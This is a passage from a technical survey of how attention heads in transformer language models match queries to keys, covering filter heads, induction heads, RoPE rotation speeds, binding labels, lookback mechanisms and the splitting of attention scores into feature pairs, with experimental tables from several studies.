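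It is less clear what filter heads write to the residual stream once they have found an item. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave the model two prompts with the same items in different orders and different questions, then moved the heads' outputs from the first prompt to the second. This made the model more likely to give the first prompt's answer, but also more likely to give whichever item held that answer's old position in the second prompt. The heads may therefore write both which item they found and where it was. The researchers consider this result somewhat inconclusive, because the outputs of earlier filter heads might also pass the question on to later ones.

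### A classifier without training

If a filter head's query stands for a category, it should also be possible to use it to classify words outside the list task. Sen Sharma and colleagues took one head and collected a query $q_c$ for each category $c$ from prompts that ask for it. To classify an object with the residual vector $x$, they computed the key that the head would produce and chose the category whose query gave the highest score:

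$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; q_c \cdot (W_K x)$$

They tested this on 238 objects in 16 categories and report strong accuracy, although they had trained nothing for the purpose.

The formula is a linear probe on the residual vector, with weights $W_K^\top q_c$. These weights come from the head's own queries and key matrix, whereas an ordinary probe learns its weights from labelled examples. The formula therefore compares a word with a category as the head does, apart from the RoPE rotation.

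The heads may also respond to whether a sentence is true, as well as to the categories of words. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave the model short texts that mixed true and false sentences and asked which ones were false. In their examples, the filter heads attended to the last tokens of false sentences, such as one naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *E.T.* The question again came after the text, so the keys at the ends of false sentences must already have differed from the others. These are individual examples with no measured success rate.

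### How much the model depends on filter heads

To measure how much the model needs these heads, the researchers disabled them by letting the last token attend only to the marker at the very start of the text. They did this for six tasks, selecting a separate set of heads for each, and tested only questions that the intact model had answered correctly:

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
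|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

In the first task, an accuracy of 22.5 percent is close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five items. Disabling a head removes its whole output, so this experiment shows that the model depends on the heads, but it doesn't show what their queries contain. The evidence for what the queries contain comes from moving them.

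Counting matches and checking whether one exists hardly depend on the filter heads. For counting, one reason could be that attention weights sum to 1, so a head that attends equally to three vehicles outputs their average, which does not by itself show that there were three. Sen Sharma and colleagues infer that the model uses additional mechanisms for counting, which they have not identified, and that it probably bypasses the filter heads when it only has to check whether a match exists.

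The queries are not always interchangeable, even among the tasks that do need filter heads. Moving them works well within the tasks of naming the first or last match, but poorly between either of these and the other tasks. The researchers suspect that queries from those two tasks mix the category with the instruction to find the first or last item.

### When the question comes before the list

In all the successful experiments so far, the question came after the list. If both prompts put the question first, moving the queries almost never has the predicted effect. In Gemma-27B, the success rate falls from 82.4 to 5.5 percent. The models answer equally well in either order, so they must be finding the item in another way when the question comes first.

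Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model checks each item against the question as it reads the list and marks the matching item in that item's residual vector, so that at the end it only needs to find the marked item. A query for "the marked item" would be the same for fruits and vehicles, which would explain why exchanging queries has so little effect.

They tested this explanation by removing the marks, replacing each item's residual vectors with ones recorded when the same word appeared in a neutral text without a question. Llama-70B's accuracy dropped to 46.1 percent when the question came first, but stayed at 96.1 percent when it came last.

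Sen Sharma and colleagues also moved the mark to a wrong item. In one example, the model has to find a vehicle or a fruit in the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". They took the vectors for "Monkey" from a prompt that asks for an animal, and those for every other item from prompts whose question the item does not fit, so that only "Monkey" carried the mark. The model then favoured the wrongly marked item when the question came before the list, but the change had almost no effect when the question came after it.

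This gives the search-key view some support. When the question comes first, the final search could rely on keys that contain little more than a mark. But to place the mark, the model must compare the meaning of each item with the question. The experiments do not show whether that comparison happens in the attention scores or in the feed-forward layers.

The two methods also seem to operate side by side. In Gemma-27B, a query taken from a prompt where the question came last still redirected the answer in 41.2 percent of prompts where the question came first. The item keys must therefore have contained enough information about the categories for the query to work, even though the model had probably marked a different item.

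### A meaningful search term is still a search term

A defender of the search-key view can accept all of these results, because the fruit query only raises the attention weight of "Peach", and the head's output still comes from the value. On this view, a query can have a meaning, as a library request for books about beekeeping does, but it only helps select the value and is not part of the output.

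This is a good defence of the weak form, but it means giving up the strong one, because filter heads need queries that specify a category and keys that describe the items. In terms of the four senses of carrying meaning, the experiments show that heads use meaning in matching, and the classifier shows that one can decode it from the keys, but neither shows that queries or keys deliver it.

Even if, as the defender could also say, a query contains only a code, such as "category 7", that every fruit has in its key, the code still describes the word. The model computes it from the word itself and gives it to fruits in any list. Similarly, many libraries shelve books on beekeeping under the Dewey number 638.1, and anyone who has the classification scheme can work out the subject from the number.

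There are even heads in which the keys hold the descriptive content and the values hold only a location. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found them in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers recorded a run with one image and a question about a heart, and then moved parts of it into a run with another image and a question about a star. They made these changes at the word that names the shape:

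| Moved from the heart run | Letter the model gives, always from the second image | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The one inside the heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The one where the first image had its star | 83.1% |
| Both | The one where the first image had its heart | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | The one inside the star, as before | 95.4% |

The queries carry the shape to look for, and the keys carry the shape in each panel. Replacing the values makes almost no difference because, as Gandikota and colleagues explain, the values carry only the panel's location, which is the same in both images. Other heads later use that location to retrieve the letter. The search-key view is right that the values supply what these heads pass on, but here they supply only a location, and the keys describe the panel's contents.

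## Matching by position, order and copied labels

Some heads find a token by a label that has little to do with the token's meaning, and the search-key view describes these heads best. The best-known examples are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "blue kite" appeared earlier and "blue" now appears again, an induction head attends to "kite", the token that followed "blue" last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by this behavior on repeated random tokens.

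### Keys that hold the previous word

An induction head needs help from a head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues worked out the steps in small models that have only attention layers. Take the text "blue kite red owl blue":

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "kite" now also encodes "blue".
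2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from what the first head wrote. The key of "kite" therefore encodes "blue".
3. The query at the final "blue" encodes "blue" and matches the key of "kite". The head fetches the value of "kite", and the model predicts "kite".

| Position | Token | Induction head's key encodes | Its value encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | – | blue |
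| 2 | kite | blue | kite |
| 3 | red | kite | red |
| 4 | owl | red | owl |
| 5 | blue | owl | blue |

The induction head could not do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "kite" and the second "blue" share no information until the first head has copied information about the first "blue" to the position of "kite".

The algebra shows how a value turns into a key. Let $e_j$ be the initial vector of the token at position $j$, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ the OV matrix of the first head. If that head puts all its attention on the previous token, and we ignore the other heads, the residual vector after the first layer is

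$$x_j = e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The induction head's score for position $j$ then contains the term

$$\frac{e_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}}{\sqrt d}$$

The first head's OV matrix, which determines what that head outputs, is now part of the second head's score. Elhage and colleagues examined this chain of matrices in a trained model and found that tokens strongly tended to match themselves, as the explanation requires.

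In a text with "paper kite", an induction head's key for "kite" would encode "paper" and needs no information about kites. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. The key does carry information, since one could decode the previous word from it.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second kind of induction head, in which the query contains information from an earlier head. The earlier head attends from the second "blue" to the first and copies its position, 1. The later head turns this into a query for position 2, which holds "kite". This version needs position information in the residual stream, which RoPE does not add.

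In both versions, a value carries a label that a later head uses for matching. Values therefore do not carry only semantic content.

Some induction heads do respond to meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. The word-copying heads attend to the ends of multi-token words, and models rely on them to translate words. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

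### Fast rotations for position, slow ones for content

The first head in this process has to find the previous token, whatever that token is. RoPE makes this possible because it turns each pair of query and key components at a different speed. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) studies how Google's Gemma 7B uses these speeds. Each of the model's heads has 128 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

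They prove that a head can attend to the previous token as sharply as one likes if every token has the same key and the query is that key rotated by one step. A pair that turns by $g$ radians per token then adds an amount proportional to $\cos(g(r-1))$ to the score of a token $r$ positions back. The table scales the highest contribution to 10:

| Positions back | Fastest pair | Second-fastest pair | Slowest pair |
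|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

The fastest pair clearly separates the previous token from its neighbours but barely separates it from the token seven positions back, because the six radians between them are nearly a full turn. The other fast pairs help separate these two tokens because they complete their turns at different distances. The slowest pair cannot separate any of these tokens.

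Two heads in Gemma's first layer stand out for their use of the fast pairs. One attends to the previous token and the other to the current token, and both closely resemble the construction in the proof. In that construction, all keys are identical before RoPE rotates them, so they differ only by their rotation and contain nothing about their tokens, not even an arbitrary identifier. This case fits the strong form of the search-key view better than any other.

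Most of Gemma's heads mainly use the slow pairs instead, where queries and keys are both longest on average. Rewriting a head without changing its scores could lengthen its keys in one pair only by shortening its queries there, so a pair in which both are long can have a large effect on the scores. Values, which RoPE does not rotate, show no such pattern. Slow pairs suit matching by content because distance hardly affects them. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only a tenth of a radian, which reduces its contribution to the score of a perfect match by 0.5 percent.

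*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by shuffling the tokens of a text. A head behaves positionally if it keeps attending to the same positions, and "symbolically" if its attention follows the tokens to their new places. Fast pairs mostly produced positional behaviour, and slow pairs mostly produced symbolic behaviour.

The division is not strict. One Gemma head makes each token that follows an apostrophe attend to the apostrophe, which requires both the right content and position. Slow pairs also become unreliable in very long texts. A pair that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token completes about two full turns over the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 can read. Llama 3 uses slower rotations, which Barbero and colleagues think help it match content over long distances.

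They also tried leaving some pairs unrotated. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on two collections of text and measured perplexity:

| Pairs left unrotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated did no harm, which supports the idea that those pairs do not need positional information. The improvement is too small to prove much more, and on the first collection even the fastest quarter could be left unrotated without harm.

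Google has since adopted the method in Gemma 4. According to the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the layers that attend to the whole text use it, and they also use one vector as both key and value. These layers rotate the first 25 percent of the pairs, according to an engineering blog post, *Gemma 4* (2026). That share did worse than ordinary RoPE in the table, but Gemma 4's other layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, do not use the method and can presumably supply the missing position information.

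DeepSeek's latent attention also separates the two. *Tucker Attention* (2026) writes its score as a sum of a semantic part without rotation and a rotated part:

$$s_{ij} \propto q_i^{\text{sem}} \cdot k_j^{\text{sem}} + (R_i\, q_i^{\text{rot}}) \cdot (R_j\, k_j^{\text{rot}})$$

One can test a head of this type directly by computing its attention from either part alone. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) did this for a head that has 192 unrotated and 64 rotated components and helps to predict closing brackets. The head attended most to the matching opening bracket in 17.57 percent of cases, compared with 15.27 percent using only the unrotated components and 0.041 percent using only the rotated ones.

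The study then replaced the matching bracket's key with the key of a different type of bracket from the same position in another text. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Since the position was the same, the drop came from the key's content. This is only one head, and it often fails to put the most attention on the right bracket, but its limited success depends mainly on content.

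Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, argue that ordinary RoPE mixes content and position within each pair. If a pair of query components has length $\mu_q$ and angle $\phi_q$, and the matching pair of key components has length $\mu_k$ and angle $\phi_k$, the pair adds

$$\mu_q\, \mu_k \cos\big((j-i)\,g + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

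to the score. The angles $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ depend on the tokens' content, so a change in content can change the distance that the pair prefers. Their alternative, PoPE, removes these angles. Content then affects only the lengths, and position only the angle between them.

In one test, models had to find a letter in a random string and then count a given number of places to the left or right. Models with RoPE answered 11 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 95 percent for models with PoPE. PoPE's advantage on ordinary text was much smaller. In models with 774 million parameters, perplexity was 15.85 with RoPE and 15.45 with PoPE.

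Unlike RoPE models, PoPE models also made heavy use of fast rotations in every layer except the first. The preference for slow pairs may therefore be partly an adaptation to RoPE rather than something language requires. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) goes further and keeps position and meaning in separate streams throughout the model.

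### Labels that link names to facts

Position in the text is not enough when a model has to remember which facts belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a label, a "binding ID", which it adds to the vectors of both the person and the country. For a country $a$ in pair number $k$, the vector is then

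$$\text{vector} = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b(k)$ only on the number of the pair.

To isolate the labels, they averaged the vectors of many countries in second place and subtracted the average for first place. The countries themselves cancel out, leaving the difference between the two labels. They could then exchange the labels in LLaMA-30b without changing the names or countries. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text:

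| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels restored the right answers, because each person again had the same label as the right country. So, as one would expect of a serial number, it hardly matters which label a pair has, as long as both members share it. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

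The labels also depend little on the subject of the text. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in texts with three people and three countries with labels from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 percent with labels from a task about fruits and 71 percent with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88 percent with the task's own labels and 33 percent for guessing. The labels don't just record a token's position either. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that two people appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed.

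Still, the labels are not completely arbitrary, because they vary continuously and the model confuses labels that are close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method. They worked with whole residual vectors, so their suggestion that some attention heads compare the labels was speculation.

### The lookback mechanism

A head can match an arbitrary label only if the label is available at both positions. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models arrange this through a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. One, the address, goes to the token that holds the information, and the other, the pointer, goes to the token that will need it. The pointer produces a query, the address produces a matching key, and the head fetches the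 information, or payload, through the value.

Prakash and colleagues studied lookbacks in stories about what characters believe. A shortened example is: "Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Neither character sees what the other does, so the right answer to a question about the other's container is "unknown". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model finds "coffee" in two lookbacks:

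1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The labels of characters and objects are present at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup to "coffee", where they serve as the address. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds them together with the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token, where they serve as the pointer.
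4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the head fetches the label "second drink".
5. This label is the pointer for the second lookback. It matches the same label at "coffee", and between layers 52 and 56 a head fetches the word itself.

In step 4, the value carries only a label, "second drink". The next query then matches keys that contain this label. The labels copied in steps 2 and 3 must also be carried in values, because values are what a head adds to another token's residual stream. So the same order label can be part of a value, a key and a query within a few dozen layers.

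The clearest evidence comes from replacing the vector at the last token. The researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, and copied the vector at the final colon into the story about beer and coffee. The model should then answer "tea" if the vector contained the answer, or "beer", which is wrong in both stories, if it contained a pointer to the first drink. The model consistently answered "beer" with vectors from layers 34 to 52, and answered "tea" in all 80 cases with vectors from after layer 56.

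A second experiment changed the labels on the words for the drinks. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in a copy of the story, so that "coffee" came first and "beer" second, and put the vectors of these two words into the original story. Each vector replaced the one for the same word, so only the labels changed. The model then answered "beer" when asked about Carla, most reliably with vectors from layers 33 to 38.

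They also changed the labels at the characters and objects. Normally this would change both the pointer and the address, so the two would still match. The model chose the other drink only when the researchers kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the address stayed the same. As in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the result depends on whether the two copies agree.

Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback, in which a label for this sentence leads the model to information about the observed character. They replaced vectors from a story in which Bob cannot see Carla with vectors from one in which he can. Replacing the vectors at this sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges,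 only both replacements together worked, as one would expect if the label had already split into a pointer and an address. The researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback fetches.

Lookbacks resemble induction heads but involve more copying. An induction head needs a copy of "blue" only at "kite", because the word "blue" itself appears again when the model needs the match. In a lookback, the model must copy the label to both places. Prakash and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They changed residual vectors, or parts of them, rather than changing queries and keys directly, so they infer the match between query and key from where the information appears and what happens when only one copy changes.

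### Order, identity and direct pointers

Stories with two characters need only two order labels. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. For "The jam is in box Z", they work as follows:

- By order: the model works out that the jam belongs to, say, the fifth group, and retrieves the box from the fifth group.
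- By identity: the vector at "Z" encodes "jam", because an earlier head copied it there. The question "Which box is the jam in?" leads to a search for the token with "jam" attached, much as in an induction head.
- By a direct pointer: for "What is in box Z?", the answer comes before "Z" in the text. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so "jam" cannot encode "Z". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "jam" to the token "Z". When the question mentions Z, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find "jam".

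To tell these apart, the researchers again moved a vector at the last token from one text to another. The first text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In the second, Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and the question was about Ann. They took the vector from the second text just before the model retrieved its answer, "pie", and inserted it into the first:

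| If the vector holds | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| The order label "second" | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The vector might already contain the answer, which would also explain the last row. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the first text. If the vector had held the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they used vectors from one layer later, after the retrieval.

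In a list of 20 groups, order almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups, which fits the earlier finding that models confuse labels that are close together. Identity and direct pointers had more influence there, and which mattered more depended on where the answer stood within its group.

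Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula to predict the model's preference for each group $i$. It adds a bell curve around the group with the right order label, $i_P$, to a single spike for identity and another for the direct pointer:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The brackets equal 1 for the group to which identity ($i_L$) or the pointer ($i_R$) leads, and 0 otherwise. The width $\sigma$ of the curve depends on the place in the list. They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", and measured how closely its predictions matched the model's probabilities, with 1 for a perfect match:

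| Formula | Answer first in group (John) | Answer second (rock) | Answer last (piano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without identity | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact order only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Identity hardly matters when the answer comes first, and the direct pointer hardly matters when the answer comes last. This is expected if tokens can only receive information from earlier ones. A formula based on exact order alone did slightly worse on average than assuming every group was equally likely.

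Only the order labels are nearly arbitrary, like serial numbers. In retrieval by identity, the match depends on the item named in the question, and a direct pointer leads to one particular word. Models therefore add more specific information to arbitrary labels when those labels become hard to tell apart.

The researchers blocked attention to find where this information comes from. When the item named in the question could not attend to its earlier mention and the token after it, accuracy on questions that rely on the direct pointer fell to 6 percent. On questions that can use identity, accuracy was still 90 percent when the named item could not attend to any of the earlier items. The model can start a search by identity from the name in the question alone, but it has to fetch a direct pointer from the earlier text.

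The overall pattern held in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put unrelated sentences between the groups, identity had less influence and order slightly more as the text grew to 10,000 tokens, but the order labels became less precise. Almost no usable order information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

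## Which features make a query match a key

Moving a whole query or key can show that a match depends on a category or a copied label, but not which part of the vector was responsible. To find that part, one can split the score into a sum with one term for each pair of features. This works because a residual vector is roughly a sum of features, and the score multiplies two residual vectors.

### Splitting a score into pairs

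Kamath and colleagues use this sum to explain where heads attend in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Suppose the features $f_m$ are active at the searching token with strengths $\alpha_m$, and the features $g_n$ are active at the other token with strengths $\beta_n$. With the bias $b$ and the remainder $e$, the two residual vectors are

$$x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m f_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n \beta_n g_n + b + e_j$$

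Putting these into the formula for the score in plain attention and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n + \sum_n \beta_n\, b^\top W_{QK}\, g_n + \sum_m \alpha_m\, f_m^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK}\, b\Big) + \text{error terms}$$

The first sum contains the pairs. The second does not depend on the searching token's features, so it raises or lowers a token's score for every query. The next two terms are the same for every token the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The error terms show how much of the score the features don't explain.

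Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", after which the model should predict "Sue". Two features are active at the second "Mary" and two at "Sue", with their strengths shown in brackets. After scaling, the QK matrix gives 2 and 1.5 for the feature pairs that belong together and 0.1 and 0.2 for the others. These numbers are invented.

| | Key side: follows "Mary" (1.5) | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
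|---|---|---|
| Query side: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query side: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

The score for "Sue" is the sum of the four entries, 9.7. If the text also mentions an Aunt Sally, "Sally" has only the second key feature and scores 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. Between these two tokens, "Sue" gets 99.8 percent of the attention. If we remove the feature "follows 'Mary'" from the key of "Sue", both tokens score 3.4 and share the attention equally.

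Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where the two matching pairs contributed strongly to the score and the mixed pairs did not. A head that compared tokens along a single dimension could not produce this pattern. Each entry in the table would then be one number for the query feature times one number for the key feature, so the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two, but here the products are 18 and 0.12. The head therefore needs at least two dimensions to separate the two reasons for attending to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues call this account a great simplification, since they saw several other pairs contribute. One paired the query-side bias with general features of names, which makes these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

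### Aunts, opposites and correct answers

The group developed the method because its earlier maps of Haiku's computation took the attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the map showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there.

The new method first ranks heads by how much each contributes to carrying a feature from one token to another. A head's contribution depends on its attention weight and on how strongly its OV matrix turns the feature at the source into the feature at the destination. The researchers then split the scores of the heads that contribute most.

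In the Aunt Sally prompt, the queries in these heads matched keys with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers selected between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads and weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the score calculation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The values were unchanged, so the name was still available, but the heads no longer retrieved it.

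They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads make up for earlier ones that stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

In Haiku, the induction heads' key for "Sally" contained information about what kind of name "Sally" was, as well as a copy of the previous word, "Aunt". The simplest account of an induction head includes only the copy. In the heads that copied "Aunt" to "Sally", the scores came mostly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a feature for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Position presumably matters too, since a text may contain several titles, but the analysis did not include it.

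The second case was a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand" (large). A small group of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". Their scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to offer "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The query helped determine whether the model gave an opposite or a synonym, even though the heads never wrote the query to the residual stream.

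In the third case, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that fetched "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias made these heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened that tendency. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side of option B, and in two tests also added them to A or to C. The model's answer changed accordingly.

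"Correct answer" describes how 1945 relates to the question, so the model must have computed it before the match. The researchers traced part of that computation to features for the end of the war at "1945" and in the question, but error terms hid the rest. The value supplied only the letter B, which fits the weak form of the search-key view, but the match relies on one of the most informative things the model has computed about that option.

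The method has two limitations even where the features are clear. First, it explains one token's score, while attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other tokens. Features that lower another token's score can matter just as much, and researchers still have to find those by hand. Second, the role of each head can be hard to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues comment in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that the method usually doesn't yield simple attention circuits, because models spread one job over many heads.

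### The same heads in ordinary text

A short prompt written to bring out one behaviour can give a misleading picture of a head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines heads of the same model on a broad sample of text. It revisits a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions and finds no such questions among the texts where the head was most active.

The head's function turned out to be more general. Its OV matrix always copied content from the attended token. Its attention scores came from pairing a key feature that marks content as relevant with a query feature for being about to produce that content. These features differed from case to case. For example, in a sentiment classification task, the key feature for the right sentiment never occurred together with the query feature for multiple choice.

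The researchers then looked for other features with keys similar to that of "correct answer", and the closest were other marks of relevance. These features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the key matrix mapped them to similar keys. If this holds generally, the head's keys express an abstract property, "this is what is needed now", that the residual stream spreads over many separate directions. However, the comparison used cosines between keys, which can differ between equivalent ways of writing the weights. A firmer test would check whether queries give all these features similar scores. Luger and colleagues also looked at only a handful of examples and say they have no precise description of the head to test.

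Their clearest example is a head that responds to rhyme. When one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later one ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely.

| Part of the head | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Query at "gleam" | The sound "ea" at the end of a line |
| Key at the line break after "dream" | A line break after an "ee" sound |
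| Value at that line break | A line break |
| Output | Predict a line break |

The query and key carry all the information about sound, so examining only the values would not reveal the rhyme. The value contributes only a line break, as it would in an induction head that copies repeated text.

Another head links places that do not belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as cities of one country, although one of them was in a different country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the four correct ones. After subtracting the averages from the queries and keys, the researchers found that a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean cosine of 0.17, so the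 query and key matrices had reversed the relationship. Whether a query matches a key therefore depends on which combinations of features the QK matrix scores highly, and the two tokens need not be alike.

The same head shows why lists of attended tokens can be confusing. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest feature pair was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature there, so the key at "a" carried meaning that didn't come from the word itself. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

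Splitting attention scores into feature pairs, one example at a time, doesn't always reveal the rule that a head follows. Haiku divides a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second token to the first. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The feature pairs didn't show this limit. They had "1" on the key side and the three digits on the query side, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. The same head also connects the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one, so no single pair of features could describe it.

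### Comparing matches with non-matches

Kamath and colleagues needed a large set of features before they could split a score. Lee and colleagues, whose work located category directions in filter heads, instead start from one concept and look for the dimensions in which queries and keys agree on it. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches on the concept and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They multiply every component of the query by every component of the key, average the resulting tables over many examples, and subtract:

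$$\Delta C = \text{average of } q\,(k^+)^\top - \text{average of } q\,(k^-)^\top$$

Suppose queries and keys have two components. The first records a word's category and the second its grammatical number, each as 1 or −1. In matching pairs the categories agree, and in non-matching pairs they differ. The numbers are random in both. The averages are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

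The number feature no longer contributes, and what remains shows that category uses one dimension. In a real head, the dimensions don't line up with single components, so Lee and colleagues use the table's singular values. They count how many singular values are needed to account for 99 percent of the table's squared size, and treat the corresponding directions in the query and key spaces as encoding the concept.

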